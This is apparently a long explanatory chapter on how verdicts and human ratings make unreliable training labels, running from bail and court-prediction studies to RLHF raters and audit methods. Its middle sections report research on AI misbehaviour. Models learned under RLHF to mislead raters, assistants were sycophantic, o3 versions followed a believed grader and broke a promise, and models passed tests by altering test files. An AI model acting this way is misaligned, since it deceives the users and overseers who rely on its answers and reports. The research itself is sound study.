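Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 60 of those released miss court. If all 400 detained defendants would have appeared, releasing everyone would have led to 6% missing court. The figure would be 46% if none of them would have appeared, and 10% if they would have missed court at the same rate as the released defendants. The data are compatible with all of these figures.

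Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, compared five ways of handling such cases, using 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania:

| Method | What it assumes about detained defendants |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded label | They would have appeared if released |
| Label every detained defendant as missing court | They would not have appeared if released |
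| Leave them out | They are a random sample of all defendants |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them | The data include everything that influenced the judge's decision |
| Copy the labels of similar released defendants | People with similar records behave similarly |

Judges detain people they consider risky, and those people then appear in court, so the first method teaches the model that people like them are reliable. The second method makes the opposite mistake by treating the judge's prediction as a fact, so the model learns the judge's opinion.

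Steging and Zbiegień trained three types of model with each method. The predictions depended more on the method than on the type of model. But all 15 combinations scored almost the same on cases with a known outcome, from 9.8 to 11.5 on a correlation scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore give a developer little reason to prefer one method, even though the choice could change what the model predicts about a particular defendant.

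De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some of the gaps with the experts' own decisions. If experts almost always make the same decision about a certain kind of case, the developer treats that decision as correct. The researchers tested this on calls to a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. It barely changed measured performance on the real data, partly because there were few cases that staff would almost always have screened out. It helped more on a partly artificial version of the data, but the researchers had built that version so that the experts' confident rejections were correct.

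The method depends on agreement among experts being a sign of accuracy. This assumption may be reasonable when a law requires detention, or when experts get good feedback about their mistakes. It fails when experts share a misconception, as the Dutch courts did in the Schiedam Park case. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work.

### Verdicts that an appeal might have changed

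A verdict can also be unsettled because nobody asked a higher court to review it. At the European Court of Human Rights, a Chamber of seven judges hears most cases, and a few go on to a Grand Chamber of 17. In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) trained models to predict what the Grand Chamber would decide about the right to a fair trial. They had 191 cases that the Grand Chamber had decided and 5,902 that only a Chamber had decided, so how the Grand Chamber would have ruled on those was unknown.

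Steging and Zbiegień compared nine ways of handling the Chamber cases. Some left the cases out or copied the result of the most similar Grand Chamber case, while others used the individual judges' votes. For one case, the predicted score for a violation was 0.93 when training counted any case with at least one vote for a violation as a violation, but 0.02 when training used only the unanimous Chamber cases. They examined the case and found no clear reason for the difference.

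Researchers usually train models as if each Chamber decision were final. Models trained this way had a correlation of 14 with the outcomes of later Chamber cases but −5 with those of later Grand Chamber cases, slightly worse than guessing. Models trained only on Grand Chamber cases did better on the Grand Chamber, with correlations of 19 and 23. The test included only 34 Grand Chamber cases, and results varied widely between training runs, so the exact ranking is unreliable. Still, the experiment shows that learning to predict one adjudicator's decisions may not help a model predict another's, even within the same court.

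Settlements create a similar problem, because nobody knows how the court would have decided. Labeling them as losses, as Watson and colleagues did, is one way to fill in the missing result.

### Tests on acquittals and altered judgments

None of these studies compares a model's predictions with later proof of guilt or innocence. Some researchers have tested whether models predict guilt too readily, but the labels still come from courts. *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (2022) found that most of the models it examined did not apply the presumption of innocence, and recommended adding innocent defendants to the training data.

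*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) comes closest to a test of innocence. Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 South Korean criminal cases that ended in acquittal. A leading model, which other researchers had fine-tuned on real and artificially created innocent cases, classified 82.93% of the defendants as guilty. Jeong and Lee argue that the model had learned to recognise artificial signs of innocence. Its training cases also came from China, so some of the errors may be due to the change of country.

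They then had a language model play both judge and defence lawyer. The lawyer challenged the judge's view on whether the act was a crime, whether it was justified and whether the defendant was responsible for it. This reduced the share of acquitted defendants whom the model called guilty to 16.69%. But the test contained only acquittals, so a model that acquitted everyone would have had a perfect score.

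In a mixed set of Chinese cases, in which the innocent defendants were artificial, adding the lawyer reduced the false-acceptance rate, f, from 53% to 11% and the true-acceptance rate, s, from 96% to 66%. The difference between s and f rose from 43 to 55 points, so the system became better at separating guilty from innocent defendants, but it acquitted about a third of the guilty.

The Korean acquittals are also verdicts, so a model that predicted them all correctly would have learned when Korean courts have reasonable doubt rather than which defendants are innocent.

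In *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can find mistakes in Chinese criminal judgments, some of which they had altered to include a wrong charge, prison term or fine. The best of 14 models distinguished altered from unaltered judgments with 92% accuracy. This is useful evidence that models can notice legal errors, but the benchmark treats the court's original judgment as correct whether or not it was.

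## Human ratings as training labels

Juries can trust a confident witness too much, and people who rate a chatbot's answers may trust a confident answer too much. But raters and courts work under different conditions, so the size of the problem in one setting is a poor guide to its size in the other.

| | Contested criminal trial | Rating of a chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Often days | Usually minutes |
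| **Evidence** | What both sides present and the judge admits | The answer, sometimes with the material needed to check it |
| **Opposing side** | A lawyer who looks for weaknesses | Usually nobody, though the rater may see a second answer |
| **Stakes** | A defendant's freedom | At most a small payment |
| **Later correction** | Appeals and a few exonerations | Rare, but often cheap |
| **Training against the judge** | Lawyers and police learn from past cases | An algorithm adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well |

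The first three rows suggest that raters are easier to mislead than juries. A second answer is a poor substitute for an opposing lawyer, because both answers often come from the same model, neither includes a rebuttal of the other, and they may share the same mistake. Low stakes could make raters less reliable than jurors, because they have less reason to concentrate, or more reliable, because no shocking crime or angry public pushes them towards one result.

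Ratings are much easier to correct than verdicts. An exoneration usually takes many years, while anyone with the tenant's lease can check in minutes whether clause 14 lets her leave early. Researchers can also measure raters' true-acceptance and false-acceptance rates, s and f, directly by choosing questions with known answers, which nobody can do for juries in real trials.

The last row is probably the most important. A lawyer learns slowly, one case at a time, but RLHF trains a model on the scores of thousands of answers, so the model can learn to exploit even a small weakness in the judge.

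### More approval without more accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens when real people are the judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In their reading task, each question came with a long passage and two possible answers, and the language model chose one and argued for it. In their programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct. Readers without a time limit had settled the answers to the reading questions, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of its official tests, an average of 34.

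The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments on this kind of question, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests.

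They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and ten students to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per question and could look at the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own examples. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither group knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
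|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it answered correctly.

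With the general reward model, about half of the reading answers were correct both before and after training. Combined with the error rates, this implies that s − f fell from about 0.18 to about 0.04. The raters were weak judges of these answers before the model was trained, and afterward they could hardly tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Carelessness doesn't explain the change. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. A few gullible raters don't explain it either, because 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors on the later answers.

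The raters' comments and the answers themselves show that the model's arguments became more consistent after training. Before, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. Its invented quotations and statistics also became more believable. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one.

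Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers instead of the substitute rewards. Those models became more accurate, and the false-acceptance rate rose much less. Since the training method was the same, this suggests that the substitute rewards caused most of the damage.

### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found serious problems. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so it had no way to check whether a quotation was real.

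The language model usually couldn't have found the right answer either. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), but the code cut them off after fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the cut versions. When they reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

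They then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the whole passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. This time, training raised both the reward and the accuracy, which went from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed close to 50%.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the reasoning but again left out the text that had originally been missing. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn the right answers, but something else, perhaps the newer model, had removed the pattern. The original fall in accuracy was only about two points, though, so its absence is weak evidence about whether the arguments had become more misleading.

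Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would have approved more wrong answers from the repaired model. They did not retrain the programming model, but they found that its setup had also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a person who has too little time to check every answer against a long document. They added that common training software truncates long texts and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned these choices and presented its setup as ordinary RLHF.

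The reply is partly reasonable about the reward model. A 5,000-token passage takes roughly 15 minutes to read, and the raters had three minutes. But they could at least search it for a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. The reply is weaker on why the language model also lacked the text. The raters' lack of time is a good reason to study weak judging, but it doesn't justify withholding the text from the model that has to answer, because a model that can't find the truth can raise its score only by becoming more convincing.

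The human results still show that the training made wrong answers more persuasive. People approved more of them afterwards, even though the model had trained only with automatic stand-ins for human raters. The experiment does not show that RLHF has this effect when the raters and the model have the evidence they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think this study overstates how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training.

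### What a rater can reward without the evidence

Suppose raters judge answers about leases without seeing the leases. They accept 90% of polished answers and 50% of plain ones, whether or not the answers are right, because they can't tell. At first, the chatbot writes 60% of its correct answers in a polished style but only 30% of its wrong ones, perhaps because it writes more fluently about things it knows. The acceptance rates are then

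s = 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.74

f = 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.62

These ratings contain some information about the truth, and a developer who checked them against the leases would find that raters accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. But all of that information comes from the answers' style. Once RLHF has taught the chatbot to polish every answer, s and f are both 0.90 and the ratings can no longer be used to tell right answers from wrong ones, even though the raters haven't changed.

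Paying these raters more or choosing more careful ones would make little difference, just as a more careful jury could not have told that Sergeant Watts's officers had planted the drugs. The court could not get the missing evidence in those cases, but a developer can often give the rater the lease and enough time to read it.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began rolling it back three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in the update.

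OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement).

OpenAI's checks before release had mostly looked good. In a trial, a small share of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' approval, which it later called the wrong decision.

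The trial had the same weakness as testing a model of verdicts on more verdicts from the same juries. Users who reward flattery with a thumbs-up will probably also prefer the flattering version in a trial, so the trial can't expose the fault in the ratings. The expert testers were useful because they judged by a different standard.

This evidence comes from a product with a very large number of users, but OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison with the thumbs data removed. User feedback also differs from the paid ratings in the reading experiment. Users often ask questions because they don't know the answers, and they are rating responses that flatter them.

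### How often ratings favour agreement

Researchers had measured sycophancy well before that update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, even while saying "I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. All five models are now old, so these figures don't describe current ones.

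Sharma and colleagues also studied 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, then fitted a formula to predict which answer the person had preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed its chances by more than about 6 percentage points.

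Ratings like these push a model in several directions at once, and the result depends on which push is strongest for a particular question. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to select answers, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), where β is larger when developers push harder for reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Sycophancy increases if the average multiplier is larger for answers that agree with the user's false belief than for answers that correct it.

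An invented example shows why the strength of the training matters. A tenant wrongly believes that she may sublet her flat, and the chatbot is equally likely to agree with her or correct her. The correction has a reward of 0. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers are tactful and plausible, and raters prefer them to the correction 60% of the time, for a reward of 0.41. The other tenth are blatantly wrong, and raters prefer them to the correction only 1% of the time, for a reward of −4.6.

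The average reward for agreeing is about −0.1, so very light training makes the chatbot agree slightly less. But with β = 1, the tactful answers' probabilities grow by half before rescaling while the blatant answer's almost vanishes, and the chatbot agrees 57% of the time. With β = 5, it agrees 87% of the time. The raters' strong dislike of the blatant answer lowers the average reward, but it no longer limits agreement once training has removed that answer and kept the tactful ones.

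Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 answers to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

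They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers to choose from increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Optimising against these reward models therefore made the answers more truthful in the majority of cases and less truthful in a large minority. Because the questions were built to contain a mistake, the 30% to 40% figure doesn't measure how often a reward model prefers a false answer in ordinary conversations.

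Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. They have not tested this, but it would fit what OpenAI reported about its users' feedback. They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. This requires a reliable detector of such agreement, and a model trained against a detector can also learn to exploit the detector's errors.

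### Sycophancy that ratings did not cause

Language models show some deference before anyone rates their answers. Developers call a model a base model until they train it on examples of good answers and, often, on human preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions from different points in this process, across five model families.

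They distinguished how strongly a model favours an answer from how far a user's claim shifts that preference. Suppose a base model favours the right answer over a wrong one by 1 point on a logarithmic scale, and a further-trained version favours it by 3. If a user's suggestion shifts both models 2 points towards the wrong answer, only the base model changes its answer, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Most earlier studies counted changed answers, which would make the further-trained model look less easily influenced.

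By this measure, every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and a professor's claim swayed it more than an unreliable person's. This is partly sensible because professors are more often right. Training on good answers and preferences made the models harder to sway and changed the strength of this effect, but the ranking of sources stayed the same.

When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason, however, base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model. When the objection named another answer, most of the further-trained models gave up answers they were confident in about as often as answers they were unsure of. A model that treated the objection as evidence would give up its confident answers less often.

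Human ratings may strengthen this second habit without being its only source, since some of the versions that gave way had been trained only on examples of good answers and had not yet had any preference training. All the models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and answered multiple-choice questions, so the largest current models may differ.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that studies of sycophancy do not evaluate how people perceive the answers. Counting changed answers doesn't show whether a user felt flattered, noticed the change or trusted the model less because of it.

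### How well current models persuade people

Models can win people's approval by agreeing with them, but current models are also very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a person.

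The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Their group included four world champions. Coaching them with transcripts and practice against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

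The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

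Participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Whether a listener thought the speaker had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the speaker's claims that were false, and false claims left people feeling just as well informed as true ones did. A rater with three minutes to check 37 claims would have about five seconds for each.

Still, these participants were not raters. Nobody had asked them to look for errors, and most of the topics were matters of opinion. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, so the experiments show what current models can do, not what they learn to do from RLHF alone.

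Among participants the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about lasting changes of opinion but less so about training labels, because raters usually score an answer within minutes of reading it.

### When a model acts on what it thinks the grader wants

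Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so a chatbot can become agreeable or persuasive without having an internal model of the people who rate it. A more capable model might also infer what its grader rewards and optimize for that. It would then resemble the human simulator, except that it would use its model of the grader to choose actions as well as answers.

Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves exactly like a model that shares the developers' aims, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by giving models false beliefs about their grader. OpenAI collaborated on the work with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

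Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. The first copy's documents might describe a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones, and the second copy's the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If the first used single quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the 50-point difference would measure how much more the model followed the grader than the users.

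The trials must describe the grader and the users as having conflicting preferences. In early trials that described only one party's preference, the models often assumed that the others shared it, so a model that used the grader's style might have been trying to please its users.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified that party. They then applied it to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3, all from one training run that rewarded success at tasks and included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

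In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents claimed the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set claimed the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
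|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. Most of the gap therefore comes from the second column, where the model became honest once it believed the grader wanted honesty. That copy would have scored very well on an ordinary test of keeping its word, and the test would not have revealed that its honesty depended on a belief about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, produced a similar gap.

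Training that teaches a model to cheat appears to strengthen its tendency to shift towards the grader's preferred style. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to pass programming tests by altering the test files. On short programming tasks, one model shifted by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 without that training. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2.

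Højmark and colleagues tested other explanations for the trend in o3, including that later versions absorbed the documents better, and none accounted for it. But they studied a single training run, the increase was much clearer on some tests than on others, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in ways they didn't measure. The released o3 also went through further training that these versions had not.

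The study is good evidence that training against a grader can make a model more responsive to what it predicts the grader will reward. It is only indirect evidence about models trained on human ratings, because the grader in the documents was a program that scores code, not a person. A program that runs tests is usually far more consistent than a person who has three minutes to rate an answer, which may make its scoring easier to learn.

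## Audits that measure how often the labels are wrong

Developers can audit verdicts or ratings before training a model on them. An audit estimates how often V differs from T, and a good one also shows in which cases. Auditors can retest some cases, add cases with known answers, compare several judgments of the same case, or have a model search for labels that look wrong.

### Retesting a random sample

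In a retest, auditors take a random sample of labelled cases and decide each one again with better evidence than the adjudicator had. For answers about leases, an expert would read the lease. For old convictions, a laboratory might test DNA that nobody could test at the time of the trial, as in Virginia. The sample has to be random because cases that somebody already doubts are probably mislabelled more often than the rest.

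If a share e of n retested labels turns out to be wrong, chance leaves a 95% margin of roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n)

Suppose auditors retest 400 cases and find 20 errors, or 5%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/400), or about 2.1 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 2.9% and 7.1%. The size of the full dataset hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

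The usual formula is an approximation, and it assumes that the auditors fix the sample size in advance. If they check the results as they go and stop when they like the estimate, the margin of error is no longer valid. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 33,403 species labels from wildlife records in Kenya. To estimate the error rate to within 2 points, the usual formula called for 1,481 expert reviews. A method that makes no assumptions about how the errors are distributed needed 4,154, about one record in eight. The paper's own method typically needed 603, and its margin stays valid whenever the auditors stop. It draws mostly from groups of records predicted to have the most uncertainty, then weights the results to correct for the uneven selection.

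A retest is also only as accurate as the reference it uses. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares two projects in which people relabelled the same 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. One project's labels imply that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, and the other's imply 15.7%. That gap is larger than the sampling margin in the 400-case example. Courts also have cases that no test can settle, and these made up nearly half of the Virginia sample.

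### Dividing the sample by what persuades

An overall error rate of 5% doesn't show whether the errors depend on the record. In both of these invented court systems, 5% of convictions are false:

| | Share of convictions | False in system 1 | False in system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a confession** | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| **Without a confession** | 90% | 5% | 3.9% |
| **All convictions** | 100% | 5% | 5% |

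A random sample of 400 convictions would include about 40 with a confession. If six of those were false, the estimate for that group would be 15%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The auditors therefore could not rule out the 5% rate in system 1.

Auditors would do better to retest 200 convictions with a confession and 200 without. In system 2, the margins of error would then be about 4.9 points for convictions with a confession and 2.7 for those without, small enough to tell the two groups' error rates apart. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all convictions gives the overall rate, 0.10 × 15% + 0.90 × 3.9% = 5.0%. The margin of error on the overall rate grows only from 2.1 to about 2.5 points. Auditors of chatbot ratings could divide their sample in the same way, by whether an answer is polished, is long or agrees with the user.

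In the wildlife records, some labelling errors matter much more than others, which an overall error rate doesn't reflect. Landowners are paid for protecting nature based partly on a species diversity score calculated from the labels. Labelling a cow as a lion adds a rare species and can raise the score considerably, while confusing two common and closely related animals may hardly affect it. Lin and colleagues calculate a score of 8.16 from the submitted labels and 4.94 after experts corrected them.

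The sample should include rejected claims as well as accepted ones, because you can't calculate the false-acceptance rate, f, from accepted claims alone. Suppose raters accepted 6,000 polished answers about leases and rejected 4,000, and a retest finds that 15% of the accepted answers and 60% of the rejected ones are wrong. The raters accepted 900 wrong answers and rejected 2,400, so f is 900/3,300, or 27%. They accepted 5,100 correct answers and rejected 1,600, so the true-acceptance rate, s, is 5,100/6,700, or 76%. For courts, this would mean retesting acquittals, which few people have any reason to reopen.

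### Mixing in cases with known answers

To measure how often a judge or rater errs, auditors can also mix some claims they know are true and some they know are false into the ordinary work, unannounced, and count the mistakes.

Guo used controls to check a volunteer annotator who was auditing image labels. The annotator decided whether the image matched its label for each of 450 items. Thirty of these were controls, 15 with correct labels and 15 with wrong ones, and both earlier relabelling projects agreed about all of them. The annotator rejected none of the correct labels. Of the wrong ones, the annotator was unsure about one and passed 4 of the other 14, or 29%.

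These rates allow a correction:

true error rate = (observed error rate − a) / (1 − a − m)

Here a is the share of correct labels that the annotator judges wrong, and m is the share of wrong labels that the annotator accepts as correct. The formula is Rogan-Gladen again, applied to the auditor instead of the jury. On ImageNet-A, a collection of images chosen because a model had misclassified them, the annotator judged 10% of the labels to be wrong. If there were no false alarms (a = 0), the corrected rate is 0.10/0.71, or about 14%.

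That figure is based on very few controls. Missing 4 of 14 is compatible with a long-run miss rate from about 8% to 58%, which would put the corrected figure between 11% and 24%. The false-alarm rate is even less certain, because an annotator who wrongly rejects 10% of correct labels still has about a one in five chance of rejecting none of 15. A 10% false-alarm rate could account for the whole observed 10%. Measuring a 29% miss rate to within 5 points would take about 320 controls with wrong labels.

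The controls must also resemble the real cases. Guo tested this with two AI judges whose error rates were known on several sets of images, and used those rates to correct the judges' results on 323 further images, of which 32.4% had a wrong label. Using error rates from randomly chosen images, the corrected estimate of the share of wrong labels was also 32.4%. Using rates from two sets of images that were difficult for other models, the estimates were 5.8% and 14.1%.

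For chatbot ratings, auditors would therefore need correct and wrong answers in both polished and plain styles. They could make a polished wrong answer by taking a good reply about a lease and changing the clause it relies on. If every wrong control were clumsy, raters would catch most of them, and the audit's reassuring value of f would not apply to fluent mistakes. Raters who learn to recognise the controls may also take more care over them than over their other work.

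### Comparing repeated judgments

When nobody knows the true answers, auditors can collect several judgments on each case and study the pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene published the best-known method for this in 1979. It estimates the truth about each case and the error rates of each rater together. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the calculation, which for yes-or-no claims works as follows:

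1. Start with a guess about each claim, such as the majority verdict.
2. Count how often each rater accepted the claims that currently look true and the claims that currently look false. These are provisional values of s and f for that rater.
3. Use those values to recalculate the chance that each claim is true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose half of all claims are true, and the method estimates that rater A accepts 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones, while raters B and C each accept 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones. A rejects a claim that B and C accept. The chance of this pattern is 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.018 if the claim is true and 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.144 if it is false. The claim therefore has only an 11% chance of being true, although the majority accepted it.

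Weighting raters like this can help a lot when some are unreliable. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial. With three judgments per item, the majority vote was right 81.2% of the time and the Dawid-Skene method 88.2%. With seven, those rates rose to 91.0% and 97.0%.

The multiplication in the example is valid only if the raters err independently once the truth about a claim is fixed. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that this essentially requires errors to come from slips or inattention, not from a bias related to the content. Persuasive wording creates such a bias. In an example from *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026), an annotator prefers the longer of two answers although it is worse, and reviewers who also prefer length confirm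 the choice. *JABER* proves that a method that assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in the wrong label.

Suppose developers believe that raters accept 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and that half of the answers are correct. If five raters accept an answer, the method estimates a 99.9% chance that it is correct. But if these raters accept 90% of polished answers, correct or not, a polished answer that all five accept still has only a 50% chance of being correct. The method's output would not reveal the problem, because it estimates each rater's accuracy by comparison with the emerging consensus, and raters who accept the same polished errors look accurate.

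Knowing each rater's error rates is not enough to fix this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which share training data and prompts. A method given each judge's correct error rates still chooses the wrong label, because it counts the matching votes as separate evidence. A correction based on controls avoids this problem. As *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out, it is applied to each rater separately and does not need the raters to be independent, although a single correction can fail if the error rates vary from case to case.

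Auditors can make judgments more independent by hiding human annotators' answers from one another and using AI models from different families, as *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) recommends. These steps prevent copying and reduce quirks that related models share, but they do little when the answer being judged misleads everyone who reads it.

Yang and colleagues instead consider two explanations for agreement among reviews: the label is right, or it is wrong and the reviews share a bias toward it. When further reviews can't distinguish the two, their system can request a new label or an arbitrator's decision. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65%, compared with estimating correctness and bias separately. The gain is modest, and the system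 must be given the strength of the bias's effect on judgments in advance.

### When the judge and jury agree

Courts rarely produce repeated judgments of the same case, but the judge at a jury trial also hears the case and can record a private verdict. Spencer (2007), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, used such records from 290 American criminal trials in 2000 and 2001, and found that judge and jury agreed in 77% of them. Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues, in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, report that this is essentially the rate Kalven and Zeisel found almost 50 years earlier.

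If a judge and a jury are each right with probability p, and they err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = ½ × (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))

With agreement at 0.769, p is 0.87. The equation has a second solution, 0.13, which Spencer sets aside because agreement alone can't show whether judge and jury are usually both right or usually both wrong. Choosing the higher value can only make juries seem more accurate.

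For that reason and two others, Spencer treats 87% as a probable maximum. If judges are 10 points more accurate than juries, the estimate for juries falls to 82%. It also falls to 82% if shared influences raise the agreement rate by 6.5 points, and to 78% if they raise it by 11.5. Both adjustments are plausible, since judges have more experience than jurors, and judges and juries hear the same testimony.

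Misleading evidence can make the formula give a very wrong answer. Suppose every defendant in a group of trials is innocent but signed a detailed confession, and judges and juries each convict 80% of them. If they decide independently, they agree in 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 68% of the trials. The formula then gives an accuracy of 80%, when the real figure is 20%.

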